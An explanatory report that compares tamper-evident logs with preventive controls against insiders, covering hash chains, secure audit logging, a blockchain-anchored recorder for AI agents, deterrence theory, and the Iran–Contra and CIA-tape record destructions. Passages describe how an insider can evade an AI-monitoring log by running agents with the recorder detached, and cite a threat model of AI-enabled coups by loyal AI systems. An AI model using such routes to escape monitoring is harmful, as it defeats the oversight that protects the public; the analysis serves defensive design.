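# Tamper evidence versus prevention against insiders who control most safeguards

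## What tamper evidence is and when it can restrain an insider

Something is tamper-evident if altering, deleting or bypassing it leaves a sign that others can detect. For example, anyone can tear the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, but the next person to open the bottle will see the tear. A lock on the medicine cabinet, by contrast, keeps people out. The lock is usually better protection against a stranger, but it does very little against the cabinet's owner, who carries the key, and the foil may not do any more.

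An insider is a person or group with authorized power over the system that a safeguard protects. One example is the chief executive of an advanced AI company whose software monitors how staff use its most capable models, blocks some requests and keeps a log. He may not know how to edit that software, but he can order the employees who do to exempt a project from monitoring and later to delete the log entries about the exemption. Another example is a head of government whose own staff keep the government's records. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize power, identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the greatest risk. It also concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends on the way to taking power.

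A safeguard that an insider can defeat may still be worth having if defeating it leaves evidence, forces them to act in the open, or puts them at risk of prosecution. Its value depends on cryptography, which is well understood, and on what other people do with the evidence, which is much less well understood.

### Prevention, evidence, overt acts and legal exposure

A preventive safeguard stops an act from succeeding, unless the safeguard itself fails. In the example, the company might split the credentials for changing the monitoring software between an engineer and an outside body, so that an order from the chief executive would not be enough to change the software.

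Tamper evidence makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it. A chief executive can still have a log altered, but someone who looks in the right place can later tell that he did. In this report, the "recipient" is the person or body that gets the evidence and could act on it, such as a board, court, regulator or newspaper.

An overt act is a step that nobody can take without others seeing it, such as publicly dismissing an official or breaking a seal in front of an inspector. It differs from tamper evidence mainly in timing. Altered records may go unchecked for years, whereas people learn of an overt act as it happens, sometimes early enough to resist.

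Legal exposure is the risk that an act will bring a criminal, civil or professional penalty on the person who does it. A statute against destroying records does not make them technically harder to delete, but it puts everyone involved at risk of a penalty, including the engineer who is ordered to delete them. An insider at the top of an organisation seldom deletes records himself, so a penalty that frightens his subordinates can restrain him even if he does not fear it.

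Real safeguards combine prevention, tamper evidence and legal accountability. If only a recorded board vote can switch off the monitoring, the chief executive cannot do it alone, the directors will know if it happens, and each director may have to answer in court for their vote.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

Most tamper-evident records rely on a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. Anyone can compute a hash with public software, without needing a secret. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation or to find a second text with the same hash.

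A hash chain ties the entries of a log together with fingerprints, called hashes. The first hash covers only the first entry's text. Each later hash covers its own entry's text and the previous hash. The table shows a log of three entries with invented hashes, which are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Hashes in the original log | Recalculated after someone deletes "off" from entry 2 and writes "on" |
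|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:00, monitoring on | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. 09:10, monitoring off by order of the chief executive | 9c72 | e05b |
| 3. 09:40, monitoring on | 27d8 | 81c3 |

If the insider changes the second entry but leaves the stored hashes alone, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets e05b where the log has 9c72. The third hash doesn't match either, even though the third entry is unchanged, because the second hash is one of its inputs.

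An insider who controls the whole log can easily change the second entry, recalculate every hash from there on and store the new values. The chain now runs 4f1a, e05b, 81c3 and is consistent, so checking the chain alone won't reveal the change.

The hash chain exposes the insider's rewrite if someone outside his control already holds the original log's last hash, 27d8. Any log he later presents must end in that value, and his rewritten log ends in 81c3. The last hash depends on every entry before it, so this one short string is enough to check the whole history, however long. It is the smallest form of an outside copy, which is a copy of a record, or of its hash, held by someone beyond the insider's control. With an outside copy in place, the chain becomes an append-only log, meaning that people can add entries but nobody can change or remove one undetected.

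An outsider who holds only a hash of the log can tell that the history they are shown is false, but not which entry changed or what it used to say. The insider can also refuse to produce the log. Holding a full copy solves both problems, but the copy is larger than a hash and includes any secrets in the log, which gives the organisation a defensible reason not to hand it over.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach define tamper evidence by what outsiders do. Auditors challenge an untrusted logger to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with what they saw earlier. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree to make these proofs efficient. If no auditor ever issues a challenge, an insider can change the log however he likes without anyone knowing, so buying a tamper-evident product is not enough.

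### Entries written before the takeover

Sending the latest hash outside once an hour leaves up to an hour of entries unprotected. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed that gap in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. A log has forward integrity if someone who takes over the machine cannot change earlier entries without being detected.

A year later, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* described a way to get this that takes little computation. An untrusted machine keeps the log and starts out sharing a secret key with a trusted machine somewhere safer. For each new entry, the untrusted machine extends the hash chain and uses its current key to compute an authentication code, a tag that only a holder of that key could have produced. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one. An attacker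 who seizes the machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can forge everything from there on. To alter entry 300, he would need its key, which he could get only by running the hash function backwards. The trusted machine kept the starting key, so it can derive all the later keys and check every tag.

The untrusted machine also commits itself to the trusted one before the log begins, so the attacker cannot wipe the log and claim that none existed. A final entry marks a proper closing, so the attacker cannot cut the log short and pass off an earlier entry as the last.

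Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an attacker who controls the machine can make it write whatever he wants. Cryptography can't stop him from deleting entries either. That takes a physical medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, and they recall that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Detection must also wait until the untrusted machine next contacts the trusted one. The designer can choose how often that happens, based on how soon he expects a takeover. If the connection is fast, reliable and constant, the machine can send each entry away as it occurs, and the scheme's more elaborate protections become unnecessary.

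The scheme suits hackers better than insiders, because a hacker takes over the machine at a particular time, while a chief executive may have had authority over it since the company bought it. If he arranged for someone to keep a copy of the starting key, forward integrity gives no protection, because whoever holds that key can forge the entire history. For the same reason, the trusted machine must also be beyond his reach. Still, Schneier and Kelsey list among their intended uses a computer controlled by a marginally trusted person who may later wish to "rewrite history". This is realistic, since many people who end up hiding something did not plan to hide it while the log was running.

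Designers of logs for AI systems have kept the same boundary. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a log they built for AI agents, programs that carry out long sequences of actions such as running commands or changing databases. They designed it for cases where the operator has an incentive to falsify the record. The recorder chains the events, groups them into batches and publishes one 32-byte hash per batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. With batches of 100 events, publication cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, and the full system added about 48 millionths of a second to each event. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different checkers, with no false alarms.

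The system was built to catch those attacks, and they were run largely on synthetic workloads, so the perfect score is less informative than the price. At about two dollars for 100,000 events, an operator cannot plausibly say that outside copies cost too much. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge two remaining gaps. Publishing the hash does not oblige the operator to hand over the events behind it. The recorder also protects only the events that reach it, and they do not try to guarantee that all events do. An insider who orders an agent to run with the recorder detached will leave behind an intact chain with no record of what the agent did.

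### What evidence has to accomplish before it deters anyone

Good cryptography raises the chance that evidence survives, but whether surviving evidence restrains the insider depends on what he expects to follow from it. The usual starting point for this question is Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime. *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted in 1974 (Becker 1974), assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability, exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources on something else. On this view, differences in what people stand to gain and lose are enough to explain why some of them offend, without assuming that offenders have a special psychology.

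Becker works with a single probability, that of conviction. For an insider who can interfere at several points it helps to split the probability up. Let G be what the act is worth to him. Let p be the chance that evidence of it survives, r the chance that surviving evidence reaches a recipient, and a the chance that a recipient who has it acts in time. Let L be the loss that this action then imposes on him. The threat deters him when

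p × r × a × L > G.

Each probability is conditional on the previous step, so multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of research on criminal punishment, divides the certainty of punishment in the same way, into the probability of apprehension, the probability of conviction given apprehension, and so on.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that evidence survives 90% of the time, reaches a recipient 50% of the time, and leads that recipient to act in time in 40% of cases. Then p × r × a is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.18, and L must exceed about 5.6G. An insider who stands to gain $10 million would have to face a loss worth more than $55 million to him.

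If engineers perfect the record, raising p from 0.9 to 1, the product rises to 0.20 and the required loss falls only to 5G. Doubling a from 0.4 to 0.8 instead raises the product to 0.36 and cuts the required loss to about 2.8G, and doubling r has the same effect. The same percentage improvement in any factor reduces the required loss equally, but p has almost no room left to improve. If any factor is zero, no penalty is large enough, whatever the values of the others.

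What counts towards L depends on whether the insider keeps what he took. If he does, L is the punishment alone. If he also loses the gain when caught, the forfeited G counts towards L, and in the first example a further punishment of about 4.6G would be enough. Insiders who falsify records often keep the benefit, because an email that nobody can recover is still missing after the trial.

The condition also depends on what the insider believes the probabilities are. He may misjudge them, or judge them correctly and not care. Nagin describes a study by Randi Hjalmarsson of young men in the United States reaching the age at which adult courts handle their cases. Their estimates of the chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that their reported offending changed.

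Nagin concludes from his review of the evidence that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the punishment. A severe enough L can in principle make up for small probabilities, but the evidence he reviews gives little support to that idea. Federal prosecution of gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, which brought much longer sentences, had no apparent deterrent effect. California's law imposing 25 years or more for a third serious offence was associated with arrest rates only about 20 per cent lower among people who already had two. In a randomized trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent prospect of even a short time in jail, a mild but nearly certain penalty, made people pay.

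None of these people was running a company or a country, and someone who can hire the best lawyers may well read a statute differently from a twenty-year-old with two convictions. But if insiders even roughly resemble other offenders, the maximum sentence is the least promising of these quantities to change, though lawmakers usually respond to a scandal over destroyed records by raising it.

One of Nagin's explanations for why the certainty of being caught matters so much may apply more strongly to prominent people. Family, friends and employers impose part of the penalty for arrest, whatever the court later decides. A chief executive holds his position because directors, investors and senior staff continue to support him. Disclosure could therefore impose a good part of L on him before a prosecutor opens a case, though it might impose none on a leader whose supporters approve of what he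 did.

### Covert security, or cheating at a known risk

Cryptographers have a precise theory of protection through the fear of getting caught. It grew out of secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust one another compute a joint result from private data. Two firms, for instance, can find out which customers they share without showing each other their lists. Protocol designers had mostly assumed either that a dishonest participant follows the instructions but studies the data he receives, or that he will do anything at all. Protocols built on the first assumption are fast but give weak protection, while those built on the second give strong protection but, in 2007, were too slow for most practical uses.

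That year Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate model in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary is willing to cheat in any way but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats fairly well. Their definition requires that the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor.

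In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, one party prepares the computation in scrambled form, and the other needs some assurance that it does not compute something it should not. The preparer therefore sends two versions, and the other party picks one at random to be opened for inspection and uses the other. A preparer who has doctored one of them gets caught half the time, so ε, the chance of catching a cheater, is 1/2. With ten versions, nine of them opened, ε rises to 9/10. In its least demanding variant, the protocol takes only twice the work of one that trusts everybody to follow the rules. Aumann and Lindell stress that the guarantee is weaker in return, since a cheater who escapes detection may learn the other party's private data or bias the result.

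Before settling on this definition, Aumann and Lindell rejected a simpler one that counted cheating as detectable if it produced messages that differ from honest ones. They rejected it because the honest parties may have no feasible way to notice the difference, a problem that also applies to logs. They therefore required the protocol itself to detect cheating and announce which party had cheated. In terms of the deterrence condition, they did not accept a high p as a substitute for r.

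The victim now knows about the cheating, but perhaps nobody else does. In *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi pointed out that a victim in the original scheme cannot convince a third party, because anyone could fabricate a transcript that looks just like an encounter with a cheat. Their example is an ordinary citizen dealing with a powerful company: "who would believe her without any proof?" In their "publicly verifiable" version, a victim who detects cheating also obtains a certificate that any judge can check. Nobody can forge a certificate against an honest party, and publishing one does not reveal the victim's secrets.

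Signing every message would not have been enough, because a cheater who sees that the next question will expose him can break off the exchange and leave the victim with a suspicion but no certificate. Asharov and Orlandi solve this by making him commit to his answers to every possible question before he learns which one the other side has chosen. Organisations that announce their audits in advance have the same problem and seldom solve it as neatly.

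They also work out how large ε must be. Write U_h for what a party gets from behaving honestly, U_c for what it gets from cheating successfully, and U_f for what it gets when caught. Honesty pays better when

ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

This is the earlier condition in different notation. The numerator is the gain G, the denominator is the total difference between getting away with cheating and getting caught, which is L with the forfeited gain included, and ε replaces p × r × a. Suppose, with invented values, that honesty is worth 0, successful cheating 10, and being caught by the other party alone −10. Then ε must exceed one half to deter cheating. If being caught in public is worth −90, the threshold drops to one tenth. A certificate that convinces strangers can therefore make up for a good deal of weakness in detection.

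This model does not fully fit insiders. In the strict version that Asharov and Orlandi adopt, a cheater who gets caught learns nothing, so detecting the attempt also defeats it. But a chief executive whom an auditor catches deleting a log has still deleted it. A protocol's ε is proved mathematically and applies to each attempt, while r and a depend on whether particular people open an email and have the nerve to act on it. The model also assumes a judge whom the cheater does not control.

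### The case for prevention

The argument for prevention is strongest when an insider who succeeds can escape that judge. So far a has been fixed, but for some acts it depends on whether the act succeeds. A successful embezzler still faces the same courts, while an insider who seizes control of a government may appoint the prosecutor. If success puts the insider beyond anyone's power to punish in half of all cases, a falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the illustrative figures, and the required loss doubles to about 11G. If it does so in nine cases out of ten, L must exceed roughly 56G. A person has only so much money, liberty or life to lose, so when G is lasting control of a country, there may be no available L large enough to satisfy the condition, even if every newspaper in the world has a perfect record of the act.

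Forethought expects AI to make this problem worse. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse, and evidence is valuable largely because it gives such people a reason to refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person do their jobs, fewer people remain who can act on what they learn. Forethought also argues that leaders who seized power this way could hold it indefinitely by having AI systems carry their goals far into the future. That is open to doubt, and the study itself, published in April 2025, says that all its scenarios need AI well beyond what existed then. Where those scenarios do apply, the value of a in the deterrence condition is close to zero.

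Irreversible harm is a separate reason for prevention, and it applies even where courts stay independent. Deterrence lowers the number of offences but does not stop all of them. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, given what it costs to catch and punish offenders. That is a sensible question for theft or tax evasion, because victims can be compensated and the authorities can learn from one case before the next. When a single offence causes permanent damage on a large scale, the tolerable number is close to zero, and a threat that works nineteen times in twenty is not good enough. Cesare Beccaria, whom Nagin quotes, argued more than 250 years ago that "it is better to prevent crimes than punish them".

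Forethought asks AI companies for audits, information sharing, and security that would hold even against their own senior executives. Those executives commission the security and can also order its removal. Forethought replies that some measures lie outside a leader's authority, such as government oversight or technically enforced terms of service. A leader could remove other measures, but with more difficulty if they already work well and colleagues believe in them. Forethought also argues that some leaders may never seriously consider taking power unless they see a clear opening, so even a barrier that a determined leader could break might keep them from considering it.

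Only the measures outside the leader's authority are prevention in the full sense. They work because someone else holds part of the control, and they last as long as that person stays independent. The replies about barriers that he could remove rely on something closer to deterrence. If the chief executive can abolish a control by signing an order, what deters him is that engineers must carry out the order, directors will hear of it, and the page will bear his signature and the date. If he can have a subordinate abolish the control quietly and keep no copy of the order, he is barely deterred.

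## White House email deleted during the Iran–Contra affair

In November 1986 two White House officials tried to destroy the record of secret operations they had been running. They shredded paper and deleted more than 5,700 emails, but a routine computer backup had kept copies of the emails.

In the Iran–Contra affair, officials under President Ronald Reagan sold arms to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. They also supplied the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, although Congress had banned such aid from October 1984 to October 1986. Both operations became public in October and November 1986, and the administration then announced that some of the Iranian money had gone to the contras (Walsh, 1993, *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters*). Lawrence Walsh was the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom a panel of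 judges had appointed to investigate the affair. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North ran both operations from the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president. He answered to the national security adviser, who was Robert McFarlane until December 1985 and then Vice Admiral John Poindexter. On 25 November 1986 Reagan fired North, and Poindexter had to resign.

### The email system and its backups

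The council's staff wrote to one another on PROFS, IBM's Professional Office System. *Preserving the U.S. Government's White House Electronic Mail* (Wallace, 1998) describes a system much like later email, in which users could send, file, print and delete messages. The White House Communications Agency managed it and copied everything stored on it to tape, nightly and weekly. The tapes were for restoring files after a breakdown or an accidental deletion, and the agency normally reused them after two weeks. A message that everyone had deleted in the spring would therefore not have been on any tape in November.

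Poindexter knew computers well. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, a chapter of Walsh's final report, he had set up a channel called "Private Blank Check" that let him and North exchange messages without other staff screening them. When the scandal broke, North deleted 736 messages from his files and Poindexter deleted 5,012. They had to delete each one individually. Walsh's office dates the deletions to 22–29 November. The National Security Archive's *White House E-Mail* (1995) gives the 25th as the last day, which fits better because both men lost their posts that day.

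On 28 November career staff at the Communications Agency ordered the month's backup tapes saved. They may have been responding to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who issued a preservation order the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The oldest tape they saved dated from 15 November. On a two-week cycle, the last nightly tape from before the deletions would have been due for reuse around 5 December, about a week after the staff's order.

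Investigators now had three snapshots of the system, from before and after the scandal broke. By comparing North's and Poindexter's files across the three, they could identify each message that had disappeared. They could also read those messages, which hashes alone would not have allowed.

### What the messages proved and what the shredder destroyed

Investigators from the FBI and the Tower Commission, a review board that reported to Reagan, soon obtained the tapes and used them to reconstruct the affair. The commission's report of 26 February 1987 reprinted hundreds of messages. By then the White House had given Walsh computer discs of messages. The congressional committees that held hearings that summer also relied on the messages, as did the prosecutors at both men's trials.

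The emails were most useful for showing what Poindexter had known and when. On 21 November 1986 he told the House and Senate intelligence committees that no US official had known before January 1986 about a November 1985 shipment of American HAWK missiles to Iran. But North had outlined the planned shipment to him in a PROFS message on 20 November 1985.

Another message followed an August 1986 meeting at which North falsely told the House intelligence committee that he was not raising money or giving military help to the contras. Poindexter received reports of what North had said, knew it was false, and emailed him, "Well done." The committee's chairman told colleagues that the press allegations about North could not be proven, and Congress did not reopen its inquiry until Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October.

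Witnesses reluctantly confirmed much of this in court. North often said he could not remember, and admitted many of his actions only when prosecutors confronted him with his own earlier testimony. Reagan recalled very little, and Poindexter did not testify at his own trial. The emails were dated, and their authors had written them before the scandal gave them a reason to say they had forgotten.

The messages did not settle whether Reagan had approved sending the Iranian money to the contras. Poindexter told Congress that he had deliberately kept the transfer secret from Reagan. Walsh's Office of Independent Counsel could not prove that Reagan directly approved North's crimes, according to its *United States v. Oliver L. North*.

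Less of the paper record survived. North's secretary, Fawn Hall, told Congress that she had helped him shred a stack of documents a foot and a half high. The Harvard Crimson's *Hall Testifies on Document Shredding* reported that she also carried papers past the White House guards in her boots and clothing. Nobody can say what the whole stack contained, but two other losses are easier to trace.

North recorded cash payments to contra leaders in a ledger, which he testified that he destroyed in October 1986 on the instructions of William Casey, the director of the CIA. Prosecutors later charged him with spending $4,300 of the contras' traveller's cheques on himself at grocery stores, petrol stations and other shops. He replied that he was reimbursing himself for expenses he had paid out of his own pocket. The ledger was the only record of the fund, so without it nobody could confirm or disprove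 his answer, and the jury acquitted him on that count.

The other was a Finding, a signed presidential authorisation for covert action, meant to retroactively approve the CIA's part in the HAWK shipment. Poindexter destroyed the only known signed copy in front of North. He admitted this to Congress in 1987, but Walsh's staff were avoiding his testimony for legal reasons and learned of the destruction only when North described it in court in April 1989. That was more than a year after the indictment, so they never charged it as a separate crime. Without a second copy, they had to rely on a reluctant witness to prove what Poindexter had done.

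### Why good evidence brought little punishment

In May 1989 a jury convicted North on three of twelve counts: helping to obstruct Congress, destroying and falsifying official documents, and accepting an illegal gift, a home security system. The judge gave him two years' probation, $150,000 in fines and 1,200 hours of community service. Another jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies in April 1990, and Judge Harold Greene sentenced him to six months in prison. Greene gave deterrence as his main reason, saying leniency would encourage other officials to pursue private policies in secret. An appeals court set aside North's convictions in July 1990 and Poindexter's in November 1991, each time by two votes to one.

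Congress had compelled North and Poindexter to testify in 1987 under a grant of immunity, so prosecutors could not use what they said against them. Walsh's staff sealed their evidence with the court in advance and avoided the broadcast testimony. The appeals court accepted that they had found their witnesses independently, but held that the witnesses themselves must not have used the immunised testimony, even to refresh their memories. Walsh's team returned to the trial judge to try to meet this test in North's case. McFarlane then said that watching North's testimony had influenced his own, and the prosecutors agreed to the dismissal of the remaining charges. In Poindexter's case, the appeals court also found the obstruction statute too vague to cover lying to Congress.

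The weak point in the prosecution was its reliance on witnesses, not the emails. The July 1987 hearings had influenced McFarlane, but they could not have affected a tape made in November 1986. But prosecutors still needed people to explain the documents and to testify about what the documents left out.

Walsh had lost the most serious charges against North before the trial began. The judge ruled that a fair trial required disclosing classified information, including country names that the press had already published. The Reagan administration refused to release it, so in January 1989 Walsh dropped the conspiracy and theft counts, which covered the diversion of money to the contras, to save the rest of the case. By withholding the information, the administration helped decide which charges against its own officials a jury would hear.

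On Christmas Eve 1992, President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, pardoned six people, according to the National Security Archive's history of the prosecutions. One was Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, who was awaiting trial. Weinberger's notes of a White House meeting about the HAWK shipment were to have been key evidence against him. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that Bush was at that meeting. In December 1992, Bush also told prosecutors for the first time that he had kept a diary from 1986 to 1988.

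Much of the trouble arose because the evidence had several recipients who wanted different things. Congress wanted to know whether Reagan had approved the diversion while he was still president. If it had waited for North's trial, which began in February 1989, Reagan would already have left office. Walsh wanted convictions, so he needed the two men to stay silent or testify without immunity. His office blamed Congress for the outcome, but Congress had a good reason to hurry. Having more recipients makes it more likely that somebody will act on evidence, but one recipient's actions can also prevent another from acting.

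The evidence survived and reached capable recipients, which met the first two steps in the deterrence condition, but the legal penalty was close to nothing. The Los Angeles Times (1991) counted ten convictions in the whole affair by December 1991 and no time served in prison. North and Poindexter lost their jobs, but three days before anyone saved the tapes. This record is hard to reconcile with the argument by Walsh's office that the trials showed that national security officials can be held to account.

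### The lawsuit over the remaining tapes

The White House kept the tapes from November 1986 as evidence. It planned to erase its other email backups in January 1989, when Reagan's term ended, and clear the computers for the next administration. The National Security Archive, a private library of declassified documents that is separate from the government's National Archives, learned of the plan by chance from a National Archives employee. It sued on 19 January, less than 48 hours before the planned erasure. That evening, the night before the inauguration, a judge ordered the White House to keep the backup tapes. The case became *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President*, after the journalist Scott Armstrong, one of the plaintiffs.

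The government argued that staff had instructions to print and file any email that counted as an official record, so whatever remained on the computers was an extra copy. The plaintiffs replied that nothing suggested anyone had printed and filed the messages that North and Poindexter deleted.

Four years later the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993) ruled against the government, and in August the D.C. Circuit's *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993) upheld the main points. The courts held that an email could be a federal record in its own right, even if it had been printed. A printout might show only that a message had gone to "List A", without the names on the list or when each person opened it. The appeals judges called such printouts "dismembered documents". The missing details show who knew what and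 when, which the district judge, Charles Richey, described as a key question in both Watergate and Iran–Contra. Agencies now needed approval from the Archivist, the head of the National Archives, before destroying emails that were federal records, and they had to review periodically how employees handled them. Nobody had checked the National Security Council's email at the end of Reagan's term, although officers had checked its paper files.

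These rules let outsiders challenge a destruction plan in court if they heard of it in time. Enforcement was weaker. On the last night of Bush's presidency, National Archives staff hurriedly removed thousands of tapes and disk drives from the White House. According to an internal memo cited in the National Security Archive's chronology, several sets that Richey had ordered preserved had been lost, erased or damaged. Richey held the government in contempt and threatened fines of $50,000 a day, but the appeals court set the order aside, partly because he had never set a deadline for the new guidelines he demanded.

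The ruling also left a large gap, because the Federal Records Act covers agencies but not the president's own records, over which courts have little power. Richey held in 1995 that the National Security Council, which was at the centre of the affair, was an agency. The appeals court disagreed in 1996, which put the council outside the Act.

Even after the case, the White House of George W. Bush reused its backup tapes until October 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House recycled backup tapes of e-mails* (2008). A White House analysis in 2005 found 473 days for which no email from the Executive Office of the President had survived. The National Security Archive (2008) reported that preliminary findings from a later search had cut the number to 202.

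### Whether the copy could have deterred anyone

The emails survived partly by luck. The Communications Agency routinely backed up the system, so a copy of any recent message was almost certain to exist. But it was lucky that the scandal broke while the tapes still held the messages and that someone thought to save them. By 28 November, neither North nor Poindexter had the authority to interfere. A month earlier, Poindexter headed the staff whose email was on those tapes, and he might have destroyed the messages simply by letting the agency reuse the tapes on schedule.

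There is good evidence that the staff did not know about the copies. "We thought when we deleted them from our own files, that they disappeared," an unnamed official told the Los Angeles Times. The Tower Commission likewise concluded that the writers had presumed their messages to be "protected from disclosure", as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Poindexter's behaviour also suggests this, since few people would delete 5,012 messages one at a time if they knew that copies were kept on tape.

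None of this fully proves what Poindexter believed. As a computer expert, he might have known about the tapes and counted on the agency to reuse them within two weeks. Either way, he acted as if he expected the evidence to disappear, so these tapes could not have deterred him.

Evidence found afterwards can still be very useful. The tapes gave the public a far more accurate account within three months, corrected false testimony to Congress and helped convict two men, though the convictions did not last. But collecting informative evidence and deterring misconduct require almost opposite arrangements. Officials write candidly when they don't know a copy is being kept. If they do know, the copy may stop some of them from misbehaving, while others will misbehave and keep it out of writing.

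Changes to the National Security Council's own rules made the second response easier. After the first investigations, Wallace reports, the council told staff to store as little as possible on the email system and to treat it as a substitute for the telephone. This may have been ordinary housekeeping, since the same rules told staff to print and file any message that counted as a record. In May 1992 the council installed software that required senders to label each message as a presidential record, a federal record or neither. The computer automatically sent copies of the first two kinds to the records office, so a sender could keep a message out of that office by choosing the third label.

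## Destroyed CIA tapes and deleted FEMA messages

Investigators could read North's and Poindexter's deleted emails because a backup existed. In two later cases, US officials destroyed records, and nobody is known to have kept a full copy. In November 2005, the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and the Justice Department charged nobody for it. In spring 2026, officials who ran or oversaw the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) deleted messages from the period of a dispute over halving its staff. A judge then presumed that the lost messages would have hurt the government's case.

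### Three years of asking permission

In 2002 CIA officers at a secret prison in Thailand filmed their interrogations of two al-Qaeda suspects, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The agency wanted a backup to its written notes. It also wanted protection against accusations of mistreatment if Zubaydah, who had been shot during his capture, died in custody, according to ProPublica's *Haspel, Spies and Videotape*. About 12 of the roughly 100 hours of tape showed violent treatment, including waterboarding.

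Officials soon saw the tapes as a danger to the people they were meant to protect. In October 2002 headquarters told the officers to keep filming but reuse a single tape, so that each day's recording would erase the one before. That month Jose Rodriguez, a senior counterterrorism official, asked the agency lawyer John Rizzo about destroying the existing tapes. Rodriguez feared that al-Qaeda would go after the interrogators and their families if the interrogators' faces became public. Rizzo told him to do nothing until more senior officials agreed.

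Just Security's *I'm Going to Defend My Guys to My Last Breath* quotes a 2011 memo by Michael Morell, then the CIA's deputy director, that lists people who had opposed destroying the CIA tapes or expressed reservations about it. They include two White House counsels, the vice president's counsel, the director of national intelligence, the CIA's own director and the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee.

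Meanwhile, the commission investigating the 11 September attacks asked for records of the interrogations, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2004 for documents on detainees. Zacarias Moussaoui, on trial for conspiring in the attacks, wanted evidence from captured militants. Judge Leonie Brinkema demanded that the agencies declare, under penalty of perjury, whether recordings existed. She ordered another search on 3 November 2005, although redactions in the court record hide which detainees she meant. The CIA told neither the courts nor the commission that it had the tapes.

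The Washington Post had described the secret prisons on its front page the day before Brinkema's order, and some senators wanted an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. Rizzo warned colleagues by email that such an inquiry would "obviously surface the tapes' existence". Rodriguez, now head of the clandestine service, decided to stop asking for permission. When his chief of staff, Gina Haspel, asked lawyers assigned to the service, they said that destroying the tapes was legal and that Rodriguez had the authority to order it. Haspel drafted a cable approving the destruction, Rodriguez sent it, and staff destroyed the tapes on the morning of 9 November.

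Newspapers later disagreed about the legal advice Rodriguez received. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. won't charge CIA officers in destruction of tapes* (2010) reported, citing a former CIA official, that he acted against the advice of agency lawyers. *No Criminal Charges Sought Over C.I.A. Tapes* (Mazzetti and Savage, 2010) reported that he told his superiors two agency lawyers had signed off. Both are probably right, because Rizzo had told him to wait for permission and lower-ranking lawyers told him he did not need it. The CIA says Haspel expected Rodriguez to take the draft cable to the director, Porter Goss, but Rodriguez told ProPublica he had already informed her that he would decide alone.

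The need for approval kept the tapes intact for three years, but it was only an instruction. The tapes were in a safe at the CIA's station in Thailand, and a single official was able to have them destroyed by sending a cable.

### The surviving cables and the Senate inquiry

Rodriguez left plenty of evidence that he had destroyed the tapes. He told ProPublica that he sent the cable himself so that everybody would know who was responsible. In internal emails that the ACLU obtained in 2010, he argued that "the heat" from destroying the tapes would be nothing compared with the heat if the public ever saw them. In terms of the deterrence condition, he expected someone to find out and judged the loss smaller than the gain.

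Much of the earlier correspondence also survived. ProPublica describes both the October 2002 message about reusing a tape and a 27 November 2002 cable that asked headquarters to approve the destruction. The CIA's *ACLU v. DOD Final Production* (2010), an index of documents withheld from the ACLU, lists a six-page email, dated the day after the tapes were destroyed, about a review of them. The CIA also kept the operational cables in which officers reported on the interrogations as they took place.

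Those cables are a poorer record than the tapes because the CIA's own officers wrote them. Only a few people ever compared the two. A CIA lawyer watched the tapes in late 2002 and reported that they did not deviate from the written record or from the Justice Department's guidance, according to an official text quoted in emptywheel's *Found the OGC Review* (2009). Investigators for the agency's inspector general also watched them, and his 2004 report, as Mazzetti and Savage summarise it, documented interrogators using waterboarding more often than the department had approved. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and nobody can now check them against the tapes.

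In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the tapes had existed and that the CIA had destroyed them. Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, replied that the agency had not destroyed evidence, since the cables described the interrogations, and he let Senate Intelligence Committee staff read the cables. Dianne Feinstein, who later chaired the committee, told the Senate in 2014 that the cables described far harsher treatment than the CIA had admitted. In March 2009 the committee voted to investigate the whole detention programme. The destruction therefore led Senate investigators to read thousands of pages they might otherwise never have requested.

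### Why prosecutors charged nobody

In January 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey appointed John Durham, a career federal prosecutor, to investigate the destruction. On 9 November 2010, five years to the day after the destruction, the Department of Justice (2010) announced that Durham would not bring charges over it. The five-year limit for prosecuting had just expired.

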